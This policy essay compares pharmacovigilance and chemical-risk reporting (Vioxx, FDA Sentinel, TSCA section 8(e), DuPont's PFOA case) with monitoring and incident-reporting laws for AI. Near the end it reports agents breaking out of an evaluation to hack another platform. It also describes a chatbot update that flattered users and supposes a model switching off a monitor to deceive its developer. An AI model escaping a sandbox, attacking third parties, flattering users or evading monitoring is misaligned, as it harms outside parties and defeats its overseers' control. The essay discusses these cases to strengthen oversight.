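Merck had tested its painkiller Vioxx on more than 5,000 patients by the time US regulators approved it in 1999, and about 20 million people eventually took it. Pharmacovigilance is the search for harms that such trials miss. In spontaneous reporting, doctors and patients who suspect a side effect tell the manufacturer or the regulator. In active surveillance, an independent body searches health records for harm without waiting for reports. AI has patchy spontaneous reporting and almost no active surveillance, although AI developers hold far more detailed records of how people use their products than drug companies do.

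### Where reports of side effects get lost

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learns that a new drug has injured someone only if a patient or doctor suspects the drug and chooses to report it. About 85 percent of reports go to the manufacturer, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The company then decides whether the event is serious (such as a death, a hospital stay or a birth defect) and unexpected, meaning the drug's label doesn't mention it. If it is both, the company must send the report to the FDA within 15 days (Medical Xpress, 2015). FDA reviewers look for patterns in the reports. If they find a worrying one, they may study it in a larger database before changing the label, restricting the drug or, rarely, removing it from sale.

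Most drug side effects are never reported. In 2006 Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of side effects researchers detected with the number reported. The median estimate was that 94 percent went unreported, according to the summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85 percent. Results vary widely between studies. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study in which only 4 percent of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction were reported to the national monitoring programme, and an Australian one in which staff had reported 72 percent of 81 severe skin reactions.

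Many doctors and nurses probably don't recognise side effects. In a survey described in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 55 health professionals had never reported a side effect, and 43 of them implied that they had never suspected one. Others notice harm but don't report it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys about medical devices and found that 45 percent of health professionals had come across a harmful event and 17 percent had reported one.

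At Hazell and Shakir's median rate, the 1,000 injuries would produce 60 reports, and about 51 would go to the manufacturer first. Those reports could raise a suspicion about the drug. But the FDA couldn't tell from them how much the drug increased the risk, because they wouldn't show how many people had taken it safely or how many of the 60 would have fallen ill anyway.

Reports are also slow. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* measured the time between a patient's side effect and the FDA's receipt of the report. The median delay ranged from 99 to 126 days for three drugs with side effects doctors already knew about, and from 173 to 328 days for three drugs whose side effects were not yet known. After the FDA issued warnings about the second group, the median fell to between 16 and 87 days, so reports came fastest when the regulator already knew about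 the problem.

### Late reports from manufacturers

Some of the delay happens inside companies. In *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events*, Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015) checked how often manufacturers met the 15-day deadline. Companies missed it for 160,383 of 1.6 million reports from 2004 to 2014, or about 10 percent, and 40,500 of the late reports concerned deaths, according to BioPharma Dive. Reports of deaths were more likely to be late than others, and Ma and colleagues thought companies might be taking extra time to verify them, which the rule doesn't allow.

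Accuracy matters, but a company could send a brief report on time and correct it later. Rita Redberg, who edited the journal that published the study, told readers that the FDA had not disciplined any company for missing the deadline. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events* quotes her as saying that the lack of consequences helped to explain the delays. The study could count only reports that companies eventually sent, so it can't show whether they withheld others.

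Medical device manufacturers have 30 days to file most adverse event reports. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers filed 13.6 percent of them late (Becker's Hospital Review, *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*), and two-thirds of the late reports arrived more than six months after the company learned of the event. A somewhat larger group than the late reports had missing or invalid dates, so nobody could tell whether they were on time. A regulator could fix that by refusing any report without a valid date.

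Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8 percent of the late reports, according to TechTarget's *Medical device report delays raise safety concerns*. Most companies evidently can meet the deadline, and a regulator with few inspectors could address much of the late reporting by focusing on the few that don't.

### Studies ordered after approval

When a regulator approves a drug despite unanswered questions, it can require the company to answer them while the drug is on sale. The FDA distinguishes between requirements, which carry a deadline, and commitments, which companies accept voluntarily. Since 2007 it has also been able to order a study of a suspected serious risk, but only after finding that spontaneous reports of side effects and its own surveillance system wouldn't be enough. It often uses this power for drugs but rarely for vaccines. *Characteristics of Postmarketing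 Studies for Vaccines* counted 128 studies attached to 35 vaccines approved from 2006 to 2020, only three of which the FDA had ordered under this power.

Many of the studies are late. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* followed cancer approvals for a median of about seven years. Companies had met all their obligations on time for 5 of 17 American approvals and late for another 8. Of the remaining four, two had unfinished studies that were on schedule and two had studies running behind. In Europe, companies had met every deadline for only one approval in 12. The American figures overstate how often companies met their obligations on time, because they include five obligations from which the FDA released the company. Many of the studies tested whether the drug worked, not only whether it was safe, so the results are only a rough guide to how often safety studies are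 late.

The record for voluntary commitments is even weaker. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* looked at products approved between 2009 and 2012 and found that only 15 percent of the commitments were clinical studies. Companies posted the results of most of the new trials after the FDA's deadline.

Recruiting patients is harder once any doctor can prescribe the drug, which explains some of the delay. A company already selling a drug also has little to gain from finishing a study that could lead to restrictions on it. Approval that expires unless the company delivers the results would give it a reason to hurry. Two of the doctors who testified to the US Senate about Vioxx recommended something similar.

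### The heart trial Merck didn't run

Vioxx (rofecoxib) relieved arthritis pain with less of the stomach bleeding that older painkillers cause. Gurkipal Singh, a Stanford rheumatologist, had helped estimate that such bleeding killed 16,500 Americans a year, so a safer drug would have been valuable. But he told senators in November 2004 that Merck's scientists had been worried about heart attacks since 1996 (Senate Finance Committee, *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx*, 2005). At first the scientists suspected only that older painkillers might protect the heart by reducing clotting, which would make Vioxx look worse by comparison.

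An FDA reviewer then noticed that 12 of 1,631 patients on Vioxx had suffered a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 1 of 412 on placebo. The numbers were too small to show whether Vioxx raised the risk. She wrote that a larger database would be needed to find out, but the FDA still approved the drug.

In March 2000 Merck finished a trial called VIGOR, which compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in more than 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx halved the number of serious stomach problems, but the patients taking it had about five times as many heart attacks. Nobody in the trial took a placebo, so the trial couldn't show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck checked two trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems, found no more heart trouble on Vioxx than on placebo, and concluded that naproxen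 was protective.

A large trial designed to measure heart risk could have tested that conclusion. Edward Scolnick, Merck's head of research, proposed one in an April 2000 email, in which he also said he was in "minor agony" about the drug. He wanted to give 10,000 patients Vioxx and 10,000 Tylenol. According to Insurance Journal's *Merck Scientist Testifies on Concerns About Vioxx Safety, Pressure from FDA* (2005), he later testified that his team had told him it would be unsafe to keep arthritis patients on Tylenol for so long, since it can damage the kidneys.

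A slide prepared for Merck's senior executives gave other reasons, which Singh quoted to the senators from a New York Times report: there was "no compelling marketing need for such a study", and "the implied message is not favorable".

Merck nevertheless announced in December 2001 that it would study heart risk. It planned a trial in 20,000 people with acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions in which the heart suddenly gets too little blood. California Healthline's *New Documents Raise Questions About Merck’s Knowledge of Vioxx Risk* reports that the company had contacted outside researchers and written a 70-page protocol, but executives stopped work on the trial in mid-March 2002, days before the protocol was due to go to the FDA. The trial should have produced data by March 2004. When executives stopped it, Merck and the FDA were finishing a long argument over the heart warning on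 the drug's label, but Merck said this had no bearing on the decision.

Merck set out its reasons in a briefing for the FDA, *Rofecoxib FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005). The patients would have been medically unstable, and Vioxx carried some risk of bleeding and heart failure. All of them would have needed aspirin, which might have hidden the effect Merck was looking for. It was also unclear how far the results would apply to ordinary arthritis patients. Merck instead decided to combine the heart data from three placebo-controlled trials of Vioxx for preventing or treating cancer, which together would cover more than 25,000 people.

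These are serious scientific reasons, and the substitute was a real study. But one of its three trials didn't start until 2003, and all three were designed to test possible new uses for the drug. Merck had also considered comparing Vioxx with another painkiller in arthritis patients, which would have answered the question their doctors faced. Pfizer later paid for such a trial of its rival drug, Celebrex. It enrolled about 24,000 people and took ten years, so this kind of comparison was possible but slow.

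In September 2004, one of Merck's three trials, APPROVe, showed that among people who had previously had colon polyps, those taking Vioxx had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug within a week. Raymond Gilmartin, its chief executive, told the senators that Merck had promptly disclosed its study results and had found the risk only because it kept studying the drug. Singh called the finding a lucky break, because Merck ran APPROVe to win approval for a new use.

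Gilmartin was right that Merck kept studying Vioxx, but his claim about disclosure is harder to accept. In April 2001, Merck's own analysis of the two Alzheimer's trials showed significantly more deaths on Vioxx. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, Merck did not give this analysis to the FDA or publish it in good time. By June 2003, the longer trial had recorded 26 heart attacks, strokes and similar events after the first 18 months in the Vioxx group, compared with 16 in the placebo group. Merck attributed the difference to chance because the overall rates were equal.

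An analysis described in Medical Xpress' *Adverse heart effects of rofecoxib may have been identified years earlier* (2009) found that Merck's pooled trial data linked Vioxx to heart risk by December 2000. Merck objected to the analysis. ABC News' *Vioxx Problems Known Years Before Recall* notes that outside researchers couldn't have done it at the time because they lacked access to all the data.

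David Graham, an FDA drug safety scientist, estimated that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He multiplied the extra risk in Merck's trials by the number of people who took the drug, so the estimate depends on how closely those people resembled the trial patients.

Doctors had little chance of noticing even an effect of that size. In APPROVe, 1.5 percent of patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event each year, compared with about 0.8 percent on placebo. A doctor with 50 patients on Vioxx would see three such events in four years rather than in about eight, and the patients were old enough that a heart attack would not seem unusual.

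### How Sentinel searches health records

Graham used a better method, working with Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health insurer and hospital network, to compare people who had taken Vioxx with people who had taken Celebrex. The study took nearly three years and found 3.7 times the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death at high doses of Vioxx and 1.5 times at low doses. Gilmartin objected that such studies can mislead because nobody assigns the drugs at random. He pointed out that years of such studies had suggested hormone therapy protected women's hearts, until trials showed the opposite. That is a good reason to confirm a result from records with a trial where possible, but researchers needn't wait for the trial before looking at the records.

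The FDA launched the Sentinel Initiative in 2008 to make studies of this kind routine, and moved from a pilot to the full system in 2014. According to *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system*, Sentinel uses insurance claims for more than 100 million people. The claims show which prescriptions people collected, what diagnoses they received and when they went to hospital.

In Sentinel, insurers and health systems hold the data, and the FDA chooses what to study. Each organisation converts its records to a common format and keeps them on its own computers. Sentinel's coordinating centre sends out a program, and the organisations run it and return summary results. *Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants*, a study of blood thinners, used data from four national insurers and one state Medicaid programme. The researchers didn't need patients' consent because the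 work counted as public health surveillance and used records without names. A drug's manufacturer can't stop a Sentinel study or choose what it measures.

Sentinel has found harms that large trials missed. A trial of about 70,000 infants showed no sign that the rotavirus vaccine RotaTeq caused intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel. Researchers using Sentinel's pilot system later found about 1.5 extra cases for every 100,000 first doses, and the FDA added the finding to the label.

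Monitoring after release can also give false reassurance. After the blood thinner Pradaxa went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. The agency checked records from its pilot monitoring system and announced in 2012 that bleeding didn't appear to be more common than with warfarin, the older treatment. But that analysis didn't adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. A later FDA study of 134,000 Medicare patients did, and found about 28 percent more major bleeding in the stomach and gut with Pradaxa, though fewer strokes and deaths.

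Insurance claims also seldom show whether somebody smokes or buys aspirin without a prescription, and they may lack the clinical detail needed to identify an illness. Most Sentinel partners can check a diagnosis against the full medical records, according to *Active surveillance for the safety and effectiveness of health products for COVID-19*. The same review looked at 13 active surveillance systems and found no formal assessment of how reliable any of them was. Nobody can therefore say what share of harms Sentinel misses, although Hazell and Shakir could for spontaneous reports.

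### What AI developers can see

The developer of a chatbot usually has the text of every conversation in its own app, along with the time and the account, whereas a drug company doesn't see patients take its pills. The developer has less information when another business builds a product on the model. That business knows who the users are, and the developer may keep the conversations for a few weeks or not at all. If people download a model and run it on their own computers, nobody has central records.

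Users can report a harmful answer by pressing a thumbs-down button or writing to the company, but the reports normally stay with the company. Volunteers collect cases in public databases, largely from news stories, and some laws now require developers to report certain serious incidents. AI sold as a medical device falls under the FDA's reporting rules. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found only 215 reports about medical software from 2015 to 2019, among 5.1 million for all devices. The number may be low because the software was safe, because few people used it, or because doctors did not realise that it had contributed to a mistake.

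Some developers have searched their own records for signs of harm. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, and that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The figures don't measure whether ChatGPT helped these people or made them worse.

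*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, used an automated system to search about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could seriously distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion. These occurred in one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the type. Users tended to rate potentially harmful conversations more highly than others. For harms like these, relying on complaints would work even less well than spontaneous reporting of drug side effects, because the people affected tend to be pleased with the product.

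OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab have also measured how users were doing outside the chat. In a 2025 trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and answered questionnaires about their loneliness and social lives. Those who spent longer with it each day reported more loneliness and dependence. But the participants chose how long to spend, so lonely people may have used it more.

These companies deserve credit for voluntarily publishing uncomfortable numbers. But each developer chose what to count, how to define it and when to publish, and outsiders can't rerun the analysis of its private records. A developer that found something much worse could keep it private, as Merck did for a time with its mortality analysis.

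### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the broadest duty to monitor AI after release. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its life. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for many systems. An ordinary chatbot generally isn't considered high-risk. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree to monitor their most capable models after release for systemic risks, such as help with weapons, but not for every harm to a user.

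California's SB 53 doesn't make developers study what happens to ordinary users. The state's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, comes closer. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The count will be hard to interpret, because a company that is better at recognising distress will report more referrals than one that misses it. The state could address this by giving every operator the same set of test conversations and publishing how often each one recognises distress.

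No outside body has the routine access to chatbot records that the FDA has to insurance claims. The European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models when it checks their compliance. EU platform law also lets approved researchers apply for data, but only from services the Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they measured the effects of companion chatbots on children, but this was a single inquiry rather than ongoing monitoring.

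Lawsuits can give outsiders access to more data. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Outsiders can evidently analyze conversations on a large scale, but so far those able to compel access have been looking for copied news articles.

### Adapting Sentinel to AI

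Sentinel works because insurers already record who collected which drug and who later went to hospital with what diagnosis. Chatbot accounts are a poor substitute for a list of patients. One person may have several accounts or share one with a family, and many people use AI inside other products without knowing whose model it is. Developers also rarely learn what happened after the conversation. Hospitals have no diagnosis code for a delusion that a chatbot encouraged, and many harms, such as a lost friendship or a bad investment, never produce a medical record.

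A chatbot can also change overnight under the same name, whereas a Vioxx tablet from 2000 contained the same drug as one from 2004. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas, and began withdrawing it three days later. In the study of reporting times, reports of an unknown drug side effect took a median of at least 173 days to reach the FDA. At that pace, a regulator relying on such reports would have learned of the update long after OpenAI withdrew it.

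One advantage of frequent changes is that developers often give a new version to a random group of users and compare them with people still using the old one. This comparison is fairer than the one in Graham's study of Vioxx and Celebrex, because chance decides who gets which version. OpenAI ran such a test before the April update, and the users in it seemed to like the new version. A law could require developers to measure agreed signs of harm as well as popularity in these tests, and to keep the results for the regulator. The extra cost would be small because the developer is already running the experiment.

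For harms that appear later, a legislature could copy Sentinel's division of labour. Developers would keep their records, and the regulator would decide what to ask, send each developer the same program and receive only totals. Automated systems like the one Sharma and colleagues used can already classify conversations without people reading them. An independent team would need to check a sample against the original text, because a developer might otherwise run the program on incomplete records. The regulator would also need its own experts to write the questions.

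Conversations alone can't show what happened to the users. With users' consent, a regulator could arrange to match their chats with hospital records, as in the study that the symptom-checking company declined to buy. A trusted health-data body could do the matching without showing the medical records to the developer or the chats to the hospital. People who volunteer may differ from those who don't, so the results would need careful interpretation, but they would be much better evidence than a count of complaints. Matching would also make outsiders more likely to find the harm, which gives a company more reason to do its own testing.

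Privacy is the hardest objection. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell an insurer, and a government with access to those conversations could misuse them. The law should bar the regulator from receiving individual conversations in routine searches, forbid police use of the system and require the regulator to publish every question it asks. It should also set how long developers keep the records, because a company that deletes them after a month can't answer a question about a harm that takes a year to appear. Keeping everybody's conversations for years would be a serious loss of privacy, but a random sample, stored without names and labelled with the model version that produced each answer, would be enough for many questions.

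## Making firms report what they already know

A developer that searches its records may find signs of harm that it would rather not disclose. Since January 1977, section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) has required US chemical companies to tell EPA about dangers they find. Congress worried that manufacturers had been slow to disclose what they knew. *Toxic Substances*, a history by former EPA officials (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016), gives the example of vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

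Such a duty addresses suppression but not neglect.

### How little evidence section 8(e) asks for

The duty covers anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical and "obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that it presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. They must inform EPA immediately, unless they know EPA already has the information. EPA first interpreted "immediately" as 15 working days, but since 2003 has allowed 30 calendar days.

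"Reasonably supports" is a low standard. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that reportable information usually doesn't prove that a risk exists. A company should consider how serious and how likely the effect is. The more serious the effect, the less weight the company should give to how many people are exposed. If the chemical causes cancer or birth defects in animals, the company should assume that people are exposed. It shouldn't carry out an exhaustive risk assessment before reporting, or consider how useful the chemical is.

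EPA spelled this out because recent enforcement cases had shown that some companies weighed all the evidence and then discounted the bad result. Suppose a company's new rat study finds more tumours than expected, but the company has two older studies that found none and knows that few people handle the chemical. Its toxicologists might reasonably conclude that the chemical probably doesn't cause cancer in people. EPA still wanted the company to report the new study. It also wanted reports of birth defects in animals, even when the dose had also poisoned the mothers, and of serious effects from chemicals still in development, even if the company believed nobody was exposed.

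Weighing all the evidence is good science, and a regulator has to do it before restricting anything. But if a company does it before deciding whether to report, EPA sees only the results that the company found convincing. It can't compare a doubtful result with a similar one in another company's files. The company also has a financial reason to settle doubts in its own favour. The drawback of a low threshold for reporting is that EPA receives many reports about chemicals that turn out to be harmless.

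EPA staff screen each report and decide whether the chemical needs more study. A report doesn't restrict anything by itself, but it can have large effects. Auer and colleagues recount that substantial-risk reports in the late 1990s drew EPA's attention to PFOS, a chemical in stain repellents that was toxic to animals and had spread into people and wildlife around the world. The US manufacturer agreed to stop making it, and EPA then strictly limited the use of about 270 related chemicals. Other companies have told EPA that they changed labels, stopped production or began new studies because of what they had reported.

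The weakness of this rule is that it covers only information a company "obtains". A company that never tests its chemical has nothing to report and breaks no rule. In the 2026 version of *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, its filing to justify the paperwork, EPA expects about 35 companies to send some 550 reports a year. Nearly all come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because they can afford toxicity tests. EPA describes the burden on most small firms as "effectively zero".

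The early history of TSCA suggests that duties to share results can also discourage larger firms from testing, or at least from admitting to it. Creager (2021), in *To Test or Not to Test*, describes a quick bacterial test for genetic damage that cost $1,000 to $2,000. Chemical companies were already using it routinely on potential products in 1976, and commercial laboratories expanded because they expected the new law to bring more work, but it didn't. TSCA required companies to include any safety data they had when they notified EPA of a new chemical, but by 1983 only 17 percent of the notices contained results from a test for mutations. An analyst from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment told senators that he didn't think cost explained the low share.

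Companies may have stopped running the test, or they may have run it and kept the results private. Creager points out that outsiders can't easily tell missing studies from undisclosed ones, and that companies can usually claim to be obeying the law either way.

### The amnesty of 1991

Some companies complained that EPA's fines for late reports were high enough to discourage anyone from searching old files. In February 1991 EPA responded with a one-time offer, the Compliance Audit Program. A company that joined would search its files for studies it should have reported and pay $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each late study of any other kind, up to a total of $1 million. Under the formula EPA later applied to its less serious charges against DuPont, the fine for a single study reported one year late could be about $300,000.

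Along with the offer, EPA threatened to pursue companies that stayed out. Companies that joined gave up their right to a hearing, and a senior official had to certify the final list of studies. The violations they admitted would count against them if they broke section 8(e) again. If EPA later found a study that a participant had wrongly judged not worth reporting, the ordinary fines would apply.

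These terms encouraged companies to report anything doubtful, since $6,000 was a cheap way to avoid a much larger fine. The $1 million cap encouraged it further, because a company reached the cap with its 167th animal study and paid nothing more for any study after that.

EPA had planned to finish the program by October 1991, but it ran until May 1996. EPA announced settlements with 123 companies in October 1996. According to EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* (2017), an earlier version of the same filing, the agency received 20,070 initial reports between January 1977 and November 2015, about 10,500 of them through the program. The 123 companies reported an average of about 85 studies each through the program, and together these exceeded all the initial reports EPA received outside it in almost 39 years.

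The number is good evidence that companies held thousands of studies EPA hadn't seen, and that a fixed, affordable penalty can bring such studies out. It doesn't show that companies had knowingly hidden 10,500 dangers, because some had misunderstood the rule or disagreed with EPA's reading of it, and the program's terms encouraged companies to submit borderline cases. It also doesn't show how much was left in the files of companies that didn't join, or even of those that did. DuPont joined and settled in October 1996, but it still had data from 1981 that EPA wouldn't see until more than four years later.

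### What DuPont owed for twenty years of silence

DuPont had used the chemical PFOA for its Teflon products since 1951 at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 its study of pregnant workers and their babies produced the first direct evidence that PFOA passes from a woman to her fetus. During the 1980s it also found PFOA in tap water in nearby homes at levels above its own guideline of one part per billion. It reported neither finding. In 1997 EPA used the plant's hazardous waste permit to ask for "known toxicological information" about PFOA, and DuPont replied without mentioning the 1981 data.

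EPA learned of both findings in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer for local people suing DuPont over their drinking water. He had obtained the documents through the lawsuit. EPA brought its own case in July 2004.

In a memorandum justifying the eventual settlement, EPA calculated what DuPont might owe for the 1981 data alone. The maximum fine was $25,000 a day until January 1997 and $27,500 a day after that. DuPont had withheld the data for 5,709 days at the lower rate and 1,495 days at the higher one, for a maximum of $142.7 million plus $41.1 million, or $183.8 million in all.

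EPA doubted that it could collect that much. Its policy reserved the full daily rate for failures to report that had directly disrupted its work on a serious risk. DuPont was ready to argue that it had already submitted similar animal results and that the human data merely confirmed them. No judge had ever imposed the full daily rate under section 8(e). For less serious violations, EPA's policy divided the daily maximum by 30, which would have reduced the total to $6.1 million.

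DuPont could also argue that EPA had waited too long, because the government generally has five years to seek a civil fine. EPA answered that the violation continued every day DuPont failed to report. If a judge accepted this but counted only the five years before the complaint, the fine would cover 603 days.

| Basis for the fine on the 1981 data | Amount |
|---|---|
| Every day, full rate | $183.8 million |
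| Every day, monthly rate | $6.1 million |
| Last five years only, full rate | $16.6 million |
| Last five years only, monthly rate | $0.55 million |

EPA believed it would have won both arguments. If DuPont had persuaded the judge that EPA had brought the whole claim too late, DuPont would have paid no penalty over the 1981 data.

The amnesty caused EPA more trouble over the drinking water. While running the program, EPA decided that its guidance on reporting chemicals found in the environment needed rewriting, and it suspended that part. Over five years it explained the position to companies in notices, letters, waivers and addenda, and it didn't publish the new guidance until 2003. DuPont claimed that EPA had waived enforcement for all reports of contamination. The judge said she was having "great difficulty making sense" of the documents. EPA limited this charge to the years 1992 to 1996,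 which brought the fine to about $1 million. If the five-year limit had also applied, EPA would have collected nothing. An agency that offers an amnesty for old reports should therefore not change the rules for new ones until the offer ends.

During negotiations DuPont gave EPA 41 boxes of documents. EPA had seen most of the contents before, but found three rat studies from 1997 that DuPont should have reported. DuPont also handed over blood tests showing high levels of PFOA in ten people who lived near the plant. In 2005 it settled all eight charges for a fine of $10.25 million and $6.25 million in projects. EPA used this case about concealed evidence to get new evidence as well. Most of the project money paid independent laboratories to study whether nine DuPont products break down into PFOA. The other $1.25 million paid for safer chemistry teaching in local schools.

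DuPont's fine was the largest administrative fine EPA had ever obtained, and more than ten times the agency's previous record under section 8(e). But the delay was worth a lot to DuPont. At 5 percent interest, it could have covered the fine by setting aside about $3.2 million in 1981.

The case did affect other companies. EPA said that substantial-risk reports and voluntary submissions had increased significantly since it filed the complaint, though it gave no figures. A legislature could make the next case easier by stating in the law that each day a firm fails to report is a separate violation, and that the time limit for bringing a case starts when the regulator learns of the information. It could also set the daily fine regardless of what the regulator would have done with the report, which nobody can know.

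### Three thousand reports in a queue

Reports can't trigger anything if nobody reads them. EPA (2025) announced in October that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 substantial-risk reports, which had been growing for four years. The backlog was more than five years' worth of reports at the rate EPA now expects. Staff marked 920 of the reports as high interest and sent them to colleagues elsewhere in the agency, so almost a third of the backlog was useful to somebody at EPA.

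The agency has since introduced weekly emails that alert staff to reports relevant to their work. Yet in its 2026 filing EPA wrote that it reviews all reports shortly after receiving them, and did not mention the backlog. To find out whether a reporting system works, a legislature should require the regulator to publish how many reports have arrived, how many are waiting and how long the oldest has waited, rather than rely on such general assurances.

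During those years, EPA's website automatically published any chemical report that the company hadn't marked as confidential, so journalists, scientists and other companies could read it before EPA did. The new AI laws mostly lack this safeguard.

### What AI developers have to report

California, New York and the EU now have laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents. Illinois has passed one too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The terms below come from California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the amended text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice.

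| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| What counts as an incident | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Same as California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
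| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from having good reason to believe it happened | "Without undue delay"; the Code sets 2 to 15 days |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
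| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

Both states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents, and in California they use the same online portal as developers, described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

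The state definitions are narrow. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped control. Near misses count only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

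The first big test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the attack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That fits the law's text, since nobody died and the main victim was another company rather than the developer. In August OpenAI, which had earlier opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November California's attorney general took another legal route and sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive claims about safety and building models that could endanger the public (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*).

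The Code of Practice would have fitted the attack better, because it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. But the AI Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover an accident during an internal evaluation. That would be an unfortunate gap, since developers first run their most capable models in internal testing.

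The deception clause in the state laws also repeats the problem EPA had in 1991. Suppose a model switches off a monitor while helping staff with ordinary work. Its developer investigates, concludes that the model couldn't have done much damage and so didn't materially increase catastrophic risk, and doesn't report the incident. The state never learns that three other developers have seen the same thing and reached the same conclusion. A rule modelled on section 8(e) would require a report whenever a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and would leave the state to judge how much the incident matters.

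New York's reporting deadline is harder to delay than California's. California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident, and a slow investigation can postpone the discovery. New York's 72 hours also start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if it hasn't formally decided that one has. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes this deadline as a marked departure from California's law.

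### Whether the laws punish failing to look

Section 8(e) penalizes firms only for failing to report. The two state laws go slightly further: a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks and identifies incidents, and the attorney general can seek a fine if the developer doesn't follow it. A developer that promised a biology test in its framework and then skipped it would be breaking the law. But the developer writes the framework, so it can reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

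Large developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries could be very useful because they cover bad test results as well as accidents. Read literally, though, the rule requires a summary of whatever assessments exist, so a developer that made few would have little to send. In California the developer can choose a different reasonable schedule by notifying the state, while in New York the state's office has to agree to any change.

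The EU comes closest to punishing developers for failing to look for harm. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, whatever they expect to find. Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter also agree to look for incidents, which they can do by checking news and police reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easy for users and other companies to report problems. The Commission can therefore fine a developer that heard of no incidents because it hadn't looked for any. It would have to show that the search was inadequate, which takes more work than showing that a report was late.

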